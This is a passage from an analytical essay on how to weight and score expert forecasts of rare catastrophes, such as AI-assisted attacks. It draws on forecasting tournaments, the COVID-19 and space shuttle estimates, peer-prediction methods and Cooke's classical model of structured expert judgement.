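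When an event is rare enough, anyone can look accurate by predicting that it won't happen. *An Algorithmic Approach to Forecasting Rare Violent Events* (2019) puts the chance of a shooting at any given US public school at about 0.00017 a year. A forecaster who says "never" for every school has an average Brier penalty only about 0.00000003 higher than one who knows the true rate.

Scoring experts only on the disasters that occurred would give the best score to someone who predicted a catastrophe every year. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that when events are hard to predict, even the most skilful forecasts look bad if judges consider only the extremes.

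Superforecasters earned their reputation in US intelligence tournaments, which deliberately used events that question writers thought had a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening, rather than rare ones (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). That paper, *False Dichotomy Alert*, is a reply to Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who had called tournaments a "masquerade" as a way of assessing extreme risks. Philip Tetlock, who led the superforecasting research, and his co-authors answer that tournaments were never meant to assess such risks. They expect the benefit of their methods for selecting and training forecasters to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody has tested how rare events must be before it disappears.

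They also make the fair point that officials can't act on every frightening story, and that anyone who decides which ones to ignore is judging small probabilities, whether or not they write them down. But *The Probability Conflation* (2023), their critics' reply, shows how a good record can mislead, using the example of hedge funds in 2008, when those with the best records turned out to be the most vulnerable to extreme events. A fund that collects a small premium for insuring others against a crash looks excellent until the crash comes, and an expert who always puts the chance of an attack at zero looks excellent until an attack happens.

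### How long the wait would be

Suppose two experts differ as much as the two medians in the 2025 survey on AI and biological risk. One puts the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent and the other at 1.5 percent. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 0.997 according to the first and 0.985 according to the second, so it favours the first by

0.997 / 0.985 = 1.012 to 1

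After n such years, the evidence is 1.012 multiplied by itself n times. To reach 20 to 1, a common standard for fairly strong evidence, takes

n = ln 20 / ln(0.997 / 0.985) ≈ 247 years

A single epidemic favours the second expert by 1.5 / 0.3, or 5 to 1, and cancels out the evidence from about 133 quiet years. Even if the first expert is right, there is a 52 percent chance of at least one epidemic during the 247 years. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant throughout that period, but leading models stay current for only a few months.

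Smaller probabilities take longer to tell apart. Distinguishing an annual probability of 0.1 percent from 1 percent takes about 330 years without an attack, and distinguishing 0.01 percent from 0.1 percent takes about 3,300.

Organisers could shorten the wait by asking about many rare events at once. If experts gave yearly probabilities for 250 unrelated events of this kind, one year would provide as much evidence as 250 years of watching for one. But the events would have to be unrelated, and a list that long would include many that aren't attacks, such as dam failures and freak storms. Experts who judged those well would have shown that they can estimate small probabilities, which is useful, but not that they know much about attackers.

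Another option is to watch for attempts. If both experts agree that one attempt in ten succeeds, the first expects an attempt in about 3 percent of years and the second in about 15 percent. Twenty-three years without an attempt would give 20-to-1 evidence for the first expert. But the experts may disagree about the success rate, and police may keep a foiled plot secret.

### The tournament on existential risk

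The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest attempt so far to connect short-run accuracy with judgements about catastrophe. Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast dangers to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, with some forecasts extending to 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results.

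Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
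| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If we treat each group as one forecaster and the four outcomes as independent, the results are about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That would justify weighting the experts heavily. But all four outcomes depended on how fast AI models improved. If together they provide only as much evidence as one question, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1.

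On climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate. The same tendency may have brought them closest to the low success rates in the Active Site trial. A panel that weighted people by their scores on either set of questions could mistake this tendency for skill.

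Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the fact that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, far more than choosing the better group would have.

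The most relevant result for weighting is that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought the various catastrophes were by 2100. Weights based on those questions would therefore not have systematically raised or lowered the panel's estimate of the risk. They could still have changed it a great deal, because the classical model often gives one or two experts nearly all the weight. Here, that would have meant choosing one person's estimate of the risk of human extinction almost at random.

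The institute correlated forecasters' short-run accuracy with their risk estimates, not with the accuracy of those estimates, which nobody knows. Its result therefore doesn't show that good short-run forecasters are no better than others at judging catastrophes. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 1 percent, the forecasters who are accurate in the short run all say between 0.5 and 2 percent, and the inaccurate ones are scattered from 0.001 to 50 percent with a median of 1. Short-run accuracy and the risk estimate would then have little or no correlation, although the accurate forecasters were much closer to the truth.

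The questions may also have distinguished poorly between forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) noted in an earlier post, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, that experts and superforecasters agreed on many short-run questions but disagreed strongly about extinction. If people who fear a catastrophe expect the same events by 2030 as people who don't, those events can't show who is right. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and will at least test forecasts made eight years ahead.

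### Failures with known outcomes

In some other fields, disasters have happened often enough to check experts' estimates against them. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and doctors in April 2020 how many people in the UK would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The median answer was 30,000, and the official count was 75,346. Each expert also gave a range that was meant to have a 75 percent chance of containing the true number, but only 39 of the 108 usable ranges (36 percent) contained it. For members of the public the figure was 10 percent, so the experts' knowledge had some value. The experts' median estimate of the share of infected people worldwide who would die was more than twice the later estimate, so they were not simply optimists.

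A smaller survey in March 2020 had a similar result. *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts versus Metaculus forecasts for COVID-19* reports that 18 experts expected 20,000 US cases on average by a set date. The actual number was 122,653, and only three of their 80 percent intervals contained it. The author first treated the 15 misses as separate failures, then accepted a reader's correction that experts tend to be wrong together. A shared misjudgement about how fast the virus was spreading could have caused most of them.

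Experts had instead predicted too many deaths in the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which only 37 percent of published predictions came within 50 percent of the true death toll. Of seven "best case" scenarios, four predicted more deaths than occurred. An organiser who lowered epidemiologists' COVID-19 forecasts because of the Ebola errors would have made them less accurate.

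NASA's estimate of the risk of losing a space shuttle is a well-known example of getting a small probability wrong. After Challenger broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers said about 1 in 100. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Solid-fuel rockets had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles and their crews in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

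The managers' figure was more an assumption than an estimate. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that an early study found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40, and NASA then "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. An earlier NASA analysis, done during the Apollo programme, made the opposite error by putting the chance of success below 5 percent. The agency's head stopped such work because the numbers might do "irreparable harm", and Apollo then lost nobody in space. Jones thinks fear of the risk made Apollo's engineers unusually careful. If so, the alarming forecast may have helped prevent the failures it predicted. A high uplift estimate that prompts better safeguards could look just as wrong afterwards.

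The space shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. By the arithmetic used for the epidemics, the safe flights favoured the managers' estimate of the risk over the engineers' by only 1.27 to 1, while the loss favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to 1.

Even the engineers may have been too optimistic. A later NASA study, reported in collectSPACE, put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen. Orr (2015) cites a slightly lower NASA figure, 1 in 12, for the first flight. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets often fail more than analysts predict because risk models usually describe a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers have already fixed.

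Now suppose an analyst had given those later odds, 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10, before the first launch. At those odds, 24 safe flights in a row had only a 7 percent chance, so just before Challenger's last launch the record would have favoured the managers over the analyst by 14 to 1. Either the later study overestimated the risk or NASA had been lucky. If NASA was lucky, a performance score would have steadily shifted weight to the worst forecasters until the accident.

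Feynman thought near failures were better evidence of the risk than the run of successes. He argued that if the risk was not tiny, flights should have shown near failures, and they had, since hot gas had eroded the seals on several boosters. Managers were reassured because those flights returned safely. An uplift panel could similarly score experts' forecasts of partial successes, such as the steps plotters completed before they were foiled.

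### Narrow ranges and inflated small chances

The COVID-19 experts gave ranges that were too narrow, which leaves too little probability for extreme outcomes. But when people state a small probability directly, they usually make it too large. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarises research showing that people overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid answers close to 0 or 100 percent. This is partly because there is more room to err upwards. If the true chance is 0.1 percent, an estimate can be at most 0.1 percentage points too low but almost 100 percentage points too high.

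The size of the effect can be large. In studies of how often people die from various causes, judgements cover a much smaller range than the real frequencies. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) fitted the relation

judged frequency ∝ (true frequency)ᵇ

to eleven sets of data and found b between 0.42 and 0.72, with a median of 0.48. A perfect judge would have b = 1. With 0.48, people see a cause that is a thousand times as common as another as only about 28 times as common. If experts on attacks compressed their answers in the same way, a true tripling of the risk would come out as an increase of about 70 percent. They could therefore overstate the risk and understate the ratio by which AI raises it. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, since recalling death rates for 41 unrelated causes is harder than comparing two versions of one risk.

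The same expert can overlook a rare event when giving a range and overestimate its probability when asked about it directly. If asked for a range of clock-repair costs, an expert may think only of ordinary repairs and leave out the one in 500 in which the tower collapses. If asked directly for the chance of a collapse, the expert may picture the falling masonry and say 2 percent, which is ten times too high. If the organisers widen all of this expert's answers because calibration questions showed that the ranges were too narrow, they will improve the cost range but make the direct estimate worse.

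Organisers also cannot divide every small probability by ten, because some are already too low. The shuttle managers' estimate was too low by a factor of well over a thousand. They had a programme to defend, and some members of an uplift panel will also have programmes to defend.

### Scoring against other forecasters

If the outcome won't be known in time, organisers can score experts against one another. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose this as a supplement to ordinary scoring. They prefer reciprocal scoring, a method that *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer, and the prize is larger the smaller the squared distance between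 the prediction and that median. If everyone expects the others to research the question properly, each forecaster's best strategy is to research it too and report an honest best guess.

The method can score answers to questions that no outcome will settle, such as the porter's second question, about the same year without any of the systems that pass the test. Karger, Monrad and colleagues had two teams of twelve forecasters predict each other's estimates of US deaths from COVID-19, with and without policies such as a mask mandate, and ranked the policies by the difference.

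The researchers also tested the method on questions that would soon be resolved. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the weather, share prices and COVID-19 cases. One group was promised prizes for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. The matching group's median forecasts were as accurate as the accuracy group's, and both beat the lottery group's. On the full set of percentiles, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. The experiment is good evidence that the prospect of a reciprocal score motivates people to make an effort, but it provides little evidence about rare events, because the questions were ordinary and the superforecasters whose answers served as the target were good at them.

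The difficulty is easiest to see in symbols. On a logarithmic scale, write each expert's answer as

answer = truth + shared error + own error

Subtracting the other group's median removes the truth, as intended, but also removes the shared error. The score then measures only how far an expert departs from the common view. Suppose the true yearly chance of an attack is 0.1 percent, eight experts say about 1 percent because they have all read the same paper, and the ninth says 0.1 percent. The ninth is right but differs from the others by a factor of ten, and so gets a penalty eleven times that of someone who says 2 percent, who is wrong by a factor of twenty. Similarly, two groups of shuttle managers could have perfectly predicted each other's estimate of 1 in 100,000. In April 2020, a British expert who correctly predicted 75,000 deaths would have scored worse than one who said 30,000.

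Karger, Monrad and colleagues' mathematical argument for honest reports assumes that this problem does not arise. In their model, each forecaster receives an independent signal centred on the truth, so the errors average out. But uplift experts read the same few trials and often know one another. In a comment on the 2023 post about the tournament, Vasco Grilo quotes the tournament's report as finding that about 42 percent of the experts, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. The effective altruism movement has long taken extinction from AI seriously. Two groups of experts from that pool might agree closely for reasons unrelated to the size of the risk.

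Reciprocal scoring also discourages experts from using what only they know. Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 percent. But if SaferAI's nine experts were split into groups of four and five, the chance that everyone in the group of five misses it would be 59 percent. If the information comes from a company's unpublished tests or from secret intelligence instead, the chance may be close to 100 percent.

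In output agreement, the simplest form of peer prediction, two people answer the same question and score higher the closer their answers are, which again encourages them to report only what both can be expected to know. Other forms try to give a well-informed minority more credit. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each expert for an answer and a prediction of how the others will answer, and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the panel predicted. Suppose the panel's typical prediction is that one in six experts will put the yearly chance of an attack above 1 percent, and three of nine do. Their answer scores ln(0.333/0.167) = 0.69, while the majority's scores ln(0.667/0.833) = −0.22. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the split.

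The method assumes that people who know something unusual also know that others will disagree, whereas the majority often don't realise that a different view exists. If nobody on the panel knows the missing fact, the method can't reveal it. It is also fragile in small groups. If one of the three changed sides, the bonus would fall from 0.69 to 0.29. Karger, Monrad and colleagues report that the method made answers to online surveys more honest, but the COVID-19 experts had presumably been honest too.

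### Practice with small numbers

Experts might also learn to handle small probabilities better. Forecasters can use finer distinctions than words like "unlikely". In *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) rounded 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions to coarser categories, which made the forecasts less accurate. Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precise numbers helped most on very rare events. These findings are a good reason to ask experts for numbers, but 288 questions are too few to test the smallest probabilities. Even if every question had concerned a one-in-a-thousand event, there would have been a 75 percent chance that none happened.

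The evidence for training has a similar limit. *Developing expert political judgment* found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores on ordinary geopolitical questions by 6 to 11 percent. We don't know whether it would also help people forecast an attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris suggest giving experts a comparison scale instead of asking for a percentage. The organisers name a familiar risk, such as being struck by lightning, ask whether the attack is more or less likely, and then move up or down the scale. In the comments, Stan Pinsent proposes asking first for the order of magnitude, say between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a narrower figure. Either method should stop people from writing "1 percent" when they only mean "very unlikely". The choice of reference risks could also bias answers towards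 those risks, so it would help to give half the panel a different scale and compare the results.

Some errors can be detected without waiting to see whether an attack happens. Experts contradict themselves if they give a higher chance to an attack that kills 10,000 people than to one that kills at least 100, or if they think an attack is less likely within ten years than within one. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris plan to test forecasters for such contradictions and to have them estimate tiny probabilities in simulated worlds where the organisers know the answer. A simulation can run a million years in an afternoon, so it could show whether an expert can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. Organisers could reasonably retrain anyone who can't, or ask them only about success rates and other larger numbers. An expert who passes still has to guess how many people in the real world want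 to carry out an attack.

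## Comparing the two kinds of weights on questions with known answers

Many past panels on more ordinary subjects can be used to compare performance weights with equal weights. The TU Delft database, published by Roger Cooke, collects experts' answers to calibration questions from studies that used the classical model. The first version covered 45 studies up to 2006, with 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 calibration questions each. Later studies are more alike and better documented, so recent comparisons mostly use the 49 from 2006 to 2019. Their subjects include volcanoes, melting ice sheets, airport safety and food prices after Brexit. The three closest to uplift are on terrorism, political violence and how people respond to bioterror agents.

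Most of the experts were badly calibrated. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, report that only 133 of 516 passed a calibration test at the 5 percent level. If all of them had been perfectly calibrated and the questions independent, about 490 would have passed. Judging by Calleo's simulations, dependence between the questions can explain only part of the gap. In a typical panel, the best expert's calibration score was at least ten thousand times the worst expert's. Most panels had one or two experts who passed, and equal weights give them no more influence than the other experts.

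### Why the weights need fresh questions

The simplest comparison is to score the performance-weighted and equal-weighted combinations on the calibration questions, multiplying each one's calibration score by its information score. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for the 33 studies available at the time, and the performance-weighted combination scored higher in all but one.

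That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same questions were used to set the weights. If ten experts guess at random, one of them will do best by luck, and weights that favour that expert will score well on those questions but won't help on new ones. Optimising the cutoff makes the problem worse, because the analyst picks the cutoff that gives the highest combined score.

The target questions would give the best test, but their answers rarely arrive in time, so analysts use cross-validation. They set performance weights using some of the calibration questions, then compare them with equal weights on the rest. With ten questions and an 80/20 split, they compute the performance weights from eight questions and score both combinations of the experts' estimates on the other two. They repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the two, average each combination's scores, and divide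 the performance-weighted combination's average by the equal-weighted combination's. A ratio above 1 favours performance weights.

The size of the split is a compromise between stable weights and a precise test. Weights based on only a few questions vary a lot from one split to the next, and Colson and Cooke found that they stabilize once about 70 percent of the questions are used to set them. But a test on two questions is very coarse, because the calibration score can take only five values. It is 0.94 if the true values fall on opposite sides of the median but inside the 90 percent intervals, 0.36 if they fall on the same side, 0.19 if one falls outside its interval, and 0.03 or 0.01 if both do. A single split therefore provides almost no evidence, and even the average for one study is rough, so the comparison relies on averages over many studies.

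A panel on surgical procedures in San Diego shows why it is worth testing weights on held-out questions. Performance weights scored 0.61 on the questions used to set them, compared with 0.36 for equal weights. On held-out questions, performance weights scored lower than equal weights at every split size, and less than half as high with an 80/20 split.

### Results on held-out questions

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) applied the 80/20 test to all 49 studies. Performance weights had the better combined score in 42 of them. If the two methods were equally good and the studies independent, the chance of performance weights winning at least 42 would be about two in ten million. Their combined score was typically 1.63 times that of the other method (geometric mean).

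Performance weights outperformed equal weights because they were more informative. Their average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54. Cooke and colleagues regard this as a modest loss, but calibration scores are hard to interpret without translating them into intervals. Most of these tests had two or three questions, and on a test that short a perfectly calibrated combination averages about 0.55. If the truth is equally likely to fall above or below the intervals, a score of 0.54 corresponds to 90 percent intervals that contain the truth just under 90 percent of the time, and a score of 0.43 to intervals that contain it only about 75 percent of the time.

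However, performance weights give much narrower intervals. In the 33 earlier studies, their information score was about twice that of equal weights, and doubling the score roughly halves the width of the intervals. Performance weights therefore get the higher combined score, because twice the information outweighs a fall in calibration from 0.54 to 0.43. An official planning for food prices might accept that trade-off, but one who wants to know how bad an attack could be may prefer a wide interval that misses one time in ten to a narrow one that misses one time in four.

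The gain depended mostly on whether the panel had a very good expert. The typical ratio was 2.1 in panels whose best expert had a calibration score above 0.5, and 1.2 in other panels. It was 2.0 when the formula gave one expert all the weight, and 1.4 when several experts shared it. The number of experts and the number of questions made little difference.

Performance weights improve best guesses less. The usual shortcut is to average the experts' medians. Cooke and colleagues found that this gave errors 1.46 times as large as those from combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result, and 1.65 times as large as those from performance weights. Performance weights therefore cut the error by only about 12 percent compared with equally weighted distributions, and that comparison appears to use the same questions that set the weights. An organiser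 who wants better best guesses should first collect and combine full distributions, which requires no calibration questions.

### Whether the differences are more than luck

Kevin Wilson in 2017 and Robert Winkler and colleagues in 2018 raised the more basic concern that differences between experts' scores might be mostly noise from tiredness, distraction or the particular choice of questions. Cooke and colleagues call this the random expert hypothesis and test it by shuffling answers.

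Suppose a panel has fifteen experts and ten questions. For each question, the analyst collects the fifteen answers and randomly reassigns them, one to each of fifteen invented experts. Each invented expert ends up with ten answers from a mixture of real experts. The analyst scores this shuffled panel and repeats the process a thousand times. If the real experts differ only by luck, the real panel's scores should look like those of the shuffled panels.

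In the earlier example, Experts A and B really do differ, and shuffling their answers would typically lower the average calibration score. A's 90 percent intervals missed two of the ten true values and B's missed seven, so their calibration scores were 0.83 and 0.0001, which average about 0.4. Shuffling would typically give each invented expert four or five misses and a calibration score of 0.1 or less, so neither would be as well calibrated as A.

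In the real data, the panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95 percent of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, while luck alone would produce two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues put the probability of their overall result under the random expert hypothesis at about three in a trillion, though they estimate that the hypothesis may still hold for about a fifth of the panels. Shuffling reproduced the panels' worst scores less often than their best ones, which suggests that calibration questions are more reliable for identifying bad estimators than for identifying the best one.

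Cooke and colleagues go further, arguing that if equal weights were at least as good as performance weights, the random expert hypothesis would have to be true, so rejecting it also rejects equal weights. This doesn't follow, because equal weights can do as well as performance weights even when some experts are better than others. Suppose two experts make independent errors, with an average squared error of 1 for the better expert and 1.5 for the other. A plain average of their answers has an average squared error of 0.625, lower than the better expert's alone. The best possible weights, 60 and 40 percent, reduce it only to 0.6. Organisers also have to estimate the weights from a few answers, and mistakes in those estimates can easily add more error than the 0.025 that the best weights would remove.

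The shuffling test also can't distinguish lasting skill from performance on one day. An expert who rushes through the whole questionnaire will do badly on every question, and shuffling will detect a real difference that might be gone the following week. Habits such as giving narrow ranges probably do last, though, and they are the main thing that lowers the calibration score.

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, extended the shuffling test to experts' best guesses (their medians). They found that experts also differ consistently in how close their medians come to the truth, but that this skill is only weakly related to calibration (the rank correlation between percentage error and calibration score was −0.25). The classical model may therefore give most of the weight to an expert whose ranges are well calibrated but whose best guesses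 are only average in accuracy.

The same analysis shows how often experts err in the same direction. For each answer from a 2018 panel on ice sheets, Nane and Cooke recorded the percentile of the expert's distribution at which the true value fell. Differences between questions explained 55 percent of the variation in these percentiles, and differences between experts explained less than 2 percent. The second figure understates how much experts differ, because someone whose ranges are far too narrow can miss high and low equally often and still have an average percentile near 50. But when the true value lies far above nearly everyone's median, reweighting the same experts can't correct much of the error.

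### The dispute over performance weights

In 2008, Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weights would still outperform equal weights on questions that weren't used to set them. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng followed with a larger analysis. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues then tried every possible split of the questions into one group for setting the weights and another for testing them. Their results appear below with those of Cooke and his co-authors.

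| Analysis | Studies | Questions held out | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | 14 | one at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke, 2008 | 13 | half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Lin and Cheng, 2009 | 40 | one at a time | no significant difference |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | 62 | every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | 33 | 20 percent | 26 of 33 studies |
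| Cooke and colleagues, 2020 | 49 | 20 percent | 42 of 49 studies |

These six analyses share many of the same studies, so their results are far from independent. The two least favourable results both come from removing one question at a time. Cooke (2013) argues in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that this design is biased against performance weights, using a coin as an example. One expert gives heads an 80 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent. The coin lands heads and tails equally often, so the two experts deserve equal weight and together give heads 50 percent. If the analyst removes a toss that came up tails, heads leads by one in the remaining tosses, which is enough to give the first expert four times the weight of the second. The new combination gives tails only 32 percent, and the analyst scores it on the removed toss, which was tails.

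The example is less damaging than it looks, because it assumes exactly as many heads as tails. If the tosses are random, the removed toss is independent of the others, so on average it is no harder to predict than a new one. Cooke's objection is stronger against Clemen's procedure, which pooled the predictions from all the different sets of weights and scored them together. Cooke also points out that Lin and Cheng's figures differ considerably from those in the original studies, and that their earlier analysis of 28 studies found a significant advantage for performance weights.

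The share of questions used to set the weights is also open to dispute. In 2013 Cooke advised using less than half and keeping at least eight questions for the test, but in 2017 Colson and Cooke used 80 percent. In their results, performance weights did better in 19 of the 33 studies when 20 percent of the questions set the weights, which could easily be chance, and in 26 when 80 percent did. The typical ratio was above 1 at every size, rising from 1.22 to 1.53, so the choice affects the strength of the result but not its direction.

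Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that unequal weights are unlikely to bring much benefit because reliable and valid measures of expertise are so hard to construct. Cooke (2015) replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that Bolger and Rowe had not used a large public body of performance data in their evaluation. Bolger and Rowe (2015) answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experiments can settle whether unequal weights are useful.

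They have a point that nobody randomly assigned similar panels to different methods. The Delft panels answered their questions in paid studies that had already chosen the classical model, and analysts compared the weights afterwards. A randomized experiment could capture the drawbacks of testing people, such as experts who refuse to take part or who change their answers because they know about the scores. But the database is good evidence on the narrower question of which weights work better on a given set of answers, because both combinations use the same people and questions.

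Another possible criticism is that the weights are judged by the same combined score that produces them. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) partly address this in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*. They took the 49 studies, computed weights with one measure of calibration and judged the results with others. Performance weights did better on four of the five measures. The exception was the continuous ranked probability score, which the researchers criticise for overlooking important biases. These results seem to contradict the 80/20 tests, where equal weights were better calibrated. The difference probably arises because Rongen and colleagues scored the combinations on the same questions that they had used to set the weights. All their measures assess calibration, so an official can't use them to decide whether narrower intervals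 are worth more misses.

Cooke is an author of most of the favourable analyses, including the one by Rongen and colleagues. His involvement is a reason for caution but not for dismissing them, since the answers are public and anyone can recalculate the results. Recalculating them is harder than it should be, because different researchers' programs give different numbers for the same studies. Colson and Cooke found and corrected minor errors in Eggstaff's code before using it.

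Outside research supports choosing forecasters by their record. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), a comparison of ways to collect forecasts from groups, found that superforecasters' advantage holds across systems and recommends small, select crowds. But the original superforecasters were roughly the top 2 percent of more than 3,000 volunteers. The organisers of an uplift panel choose among ten people they have already picked for their expertise, so they have much less to gain from further selection.

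### Adding weights to a Delphi panel

In the Delft record, equal weighting usually means averaging answers that experts gave once. An equal-weight Delphi also includes discussion and a second estimate, which may already have corrected some of the worst answers. Performance weights could therefore bring a smaller gain in a Delphi.

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues tested this in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (2020) with 58 people who had finished both rounds of the IDEA protocol. Working in eight groups, they forecast thirteen quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the extent of coral bleaching at the next survey. Forty percent passed the 5 percent calibration test, compared with 26 percent in the Delft studies, though the difference may be due to the questions or the people rather than the discussion.

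For the typical group, performance weights with an optimised cutoff didn't improve calibration, as the median calibration score was 0.36 with either kind of weights. The performance-weighted intervals were narrower, which raised the median combined score from 0.41 to 0.50 with global weights and to 0.60 with item weights. In some groups, the optimised combination's best guesses were further from the truth than the median individual's. Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and warn that it isn't guaranteed in other cases.

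Even this modest gain is probably too high, because the study used the same thirteen questions to set the weights and to test them. The eight groups also answered identical questions, so they provide much less evidence than eight separate trials would. The study is still the closest of these comparisons to the choice facing an uplift panel that already uses IDEA.

### A panel of ten with ten questions

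A panel of about ten people with ten calibration questions is close to the norm in the database, where 21 of the 49 studies used exactly ten questions. On questions like those, performance weights would probably earn the better combined score. But although the record supports the method in general, any one panel's weights may still be poor. The 2018 ice-sheet panel had 20 experts and 16 questions, more than most uplift panels will have. When Cooke and colleagues recomputed its weights from every possible set of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of the eight, the weight ranged from none of the total to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out.

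Ten questions are enough to identify some very bad estimators but not to rank the good ones. Cooke simulated a severely overconfident expert whose 90 percent intervals contain the truth only 60 percent of the time. On ten questions, this expert has a 46 percent chance of passing the 5 percent calibration test and a 14 percent chance of scoring higher than a perfectly calibrated expert. If several people on the panel are that overconfident, the chance that one of them scores highest is greater. By Cooke's rule of thumb, it takes about 20 questions to distinguish severe overconfidence from good calibration, and even 50 aren't enough to distinguish a perfectly calibrated expert from one whose 90 percent intervals contain the truth 80 percent of the time.

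An organiser could reasonably use ten questions to reduce the weight of experts who do very badly, while being reluctant to give all the weight to the top scorer. The ratio was higher in studies where one expert took all the weight, but those panels probably had an unusually good expert, so the higher ratio is not a reason to force that result. The organiser can also leave out the optimised cutoff, which did worse on new questions in Calleo's simulations.

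The organiser can run the 80/20 test on the panel, since a computer can work through 45 splits quickly. Colson and Cooke suggest that equal weights might be justified for a panel if performance weights win on the full set of questions but lose on the splits. The organiser should also count how often the top expert changes. If one person leads in 43 of the 45 splits, that lead at least doesn't depend on one or two lucky answers, but if four people take turns leading, the organiser has little reason to prefer any of them. Each split holds out only two questions, so a narrow win for either method is very weak evidence that it is better.

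None of these tests scored a conditional estimate of an unprecedented event. Even for the terrorism and bioterror panels, where the ratios were 1.3 and 2.0, the scores came from calibration questions with known answers. An uplift panel that draws its ten questions from AI trials would have the same limit, no matter how consistent the results were across its splits.

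## How earthquake and volcano panels weight experts

Earthquake and volcano scientists have long had to give officials probabilities for disasters that nobody has recorded at the site. Earthquake panels for nuclear power stations usually discuss the evidence at length and then weight their experts equally, while volcano panels have more often scored their experts with the classical model. The earthquake practice grew out of a disagreement between two American studies in the 1980s, and the volcano practice grew out of a public quarrel among scientists on Guadeloupe in 1976.

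### Two studies of the same power stations

An earthquake hazard study estimates how often the ground at a site will shake harder than some chosen level. Analysts list the faults and zones that could produce earthquakes near the site and add up their contributions:

yearly rate of strong shaking = sum over sources of (yearly rate of earthquakes × probability that one shakes the site that hard)

Suppose one fault produces a large earthquake every 1,000 years, with a 5 percent chance of strong shaking at the site, and a closer fault produces one every 10,000 years, with a 50 percent chance. Each fault adds 0.00005 to the yearly rate of strong shaking, for a total of 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The sum has the same form as the one for attacks, with earthquakes in place of attempts. In the eastern United States, large earthquakes are so rare that geologists often don't know where the sources are,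 so experts have to supply much of both the earthquake rates and the chances of strong shaking.

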